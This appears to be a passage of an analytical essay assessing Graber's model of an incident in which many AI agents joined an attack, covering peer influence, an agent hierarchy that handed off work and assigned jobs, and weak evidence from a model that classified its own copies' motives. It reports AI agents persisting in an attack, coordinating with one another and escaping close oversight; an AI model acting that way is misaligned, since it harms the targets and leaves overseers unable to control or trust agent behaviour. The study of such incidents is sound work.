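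Some of the agents' reasoning suggests that they influenced each other. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues also found little sign of free-riding, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This matters for Graber's argument because the feedback model failed largely when its agents waited for others to make progress. A model with more cooperative agents might produce the feedback that Graber rejects, though nobody has tested one on this record.

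Taking the discoveries as given also removes part of the feedback. Each discovery came from an agent that was already attacking, so attackers gave others reasons to join. Graber replies that a dozen or so agents made the breakthroughs, about a hundred reproduced them, and the rest mostly used the results. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which one agent passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, and the successor then assigned jobs across the group. The final model may explain how the crowd responded to the discoveries, but not their timing. Graber suggests a fuller model with a few agents that make discoveries and a large population that uses them.

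The good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Graber changed the model after seeing where earlier versions failed, then tested each new version on the same incident. In the main search with varied beliefs, only 21 of 1,296 combinations of settings fit better than the S-shaped curve. The difference in running time between attackers and others is stronger evidence, because Graber never adjusted the model to match it.

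The explanation depends on beliefs that nobody has measured. About 95% of the agents ran the same unreleased OpenAI model, so it is not obvious why their beliefs would vary so widely. But such variation is possible, since copies of R1 reached different conclusions from identical prompts in the mutual fund experiment.

The evidence about motives is also limited, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers did not have time to check its classification of motives in detail.

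Graber proposes comparing agents that arrived in the same hour and had the same running time left. If those given work by a coordinator attacked earlier or more often than the others, agents must have influenced one another directly. The published data do not show which agents were given such work. Operators could make this comparison possible after future incidents by recording what each agent read before it acted in a log that the agents can't alter.
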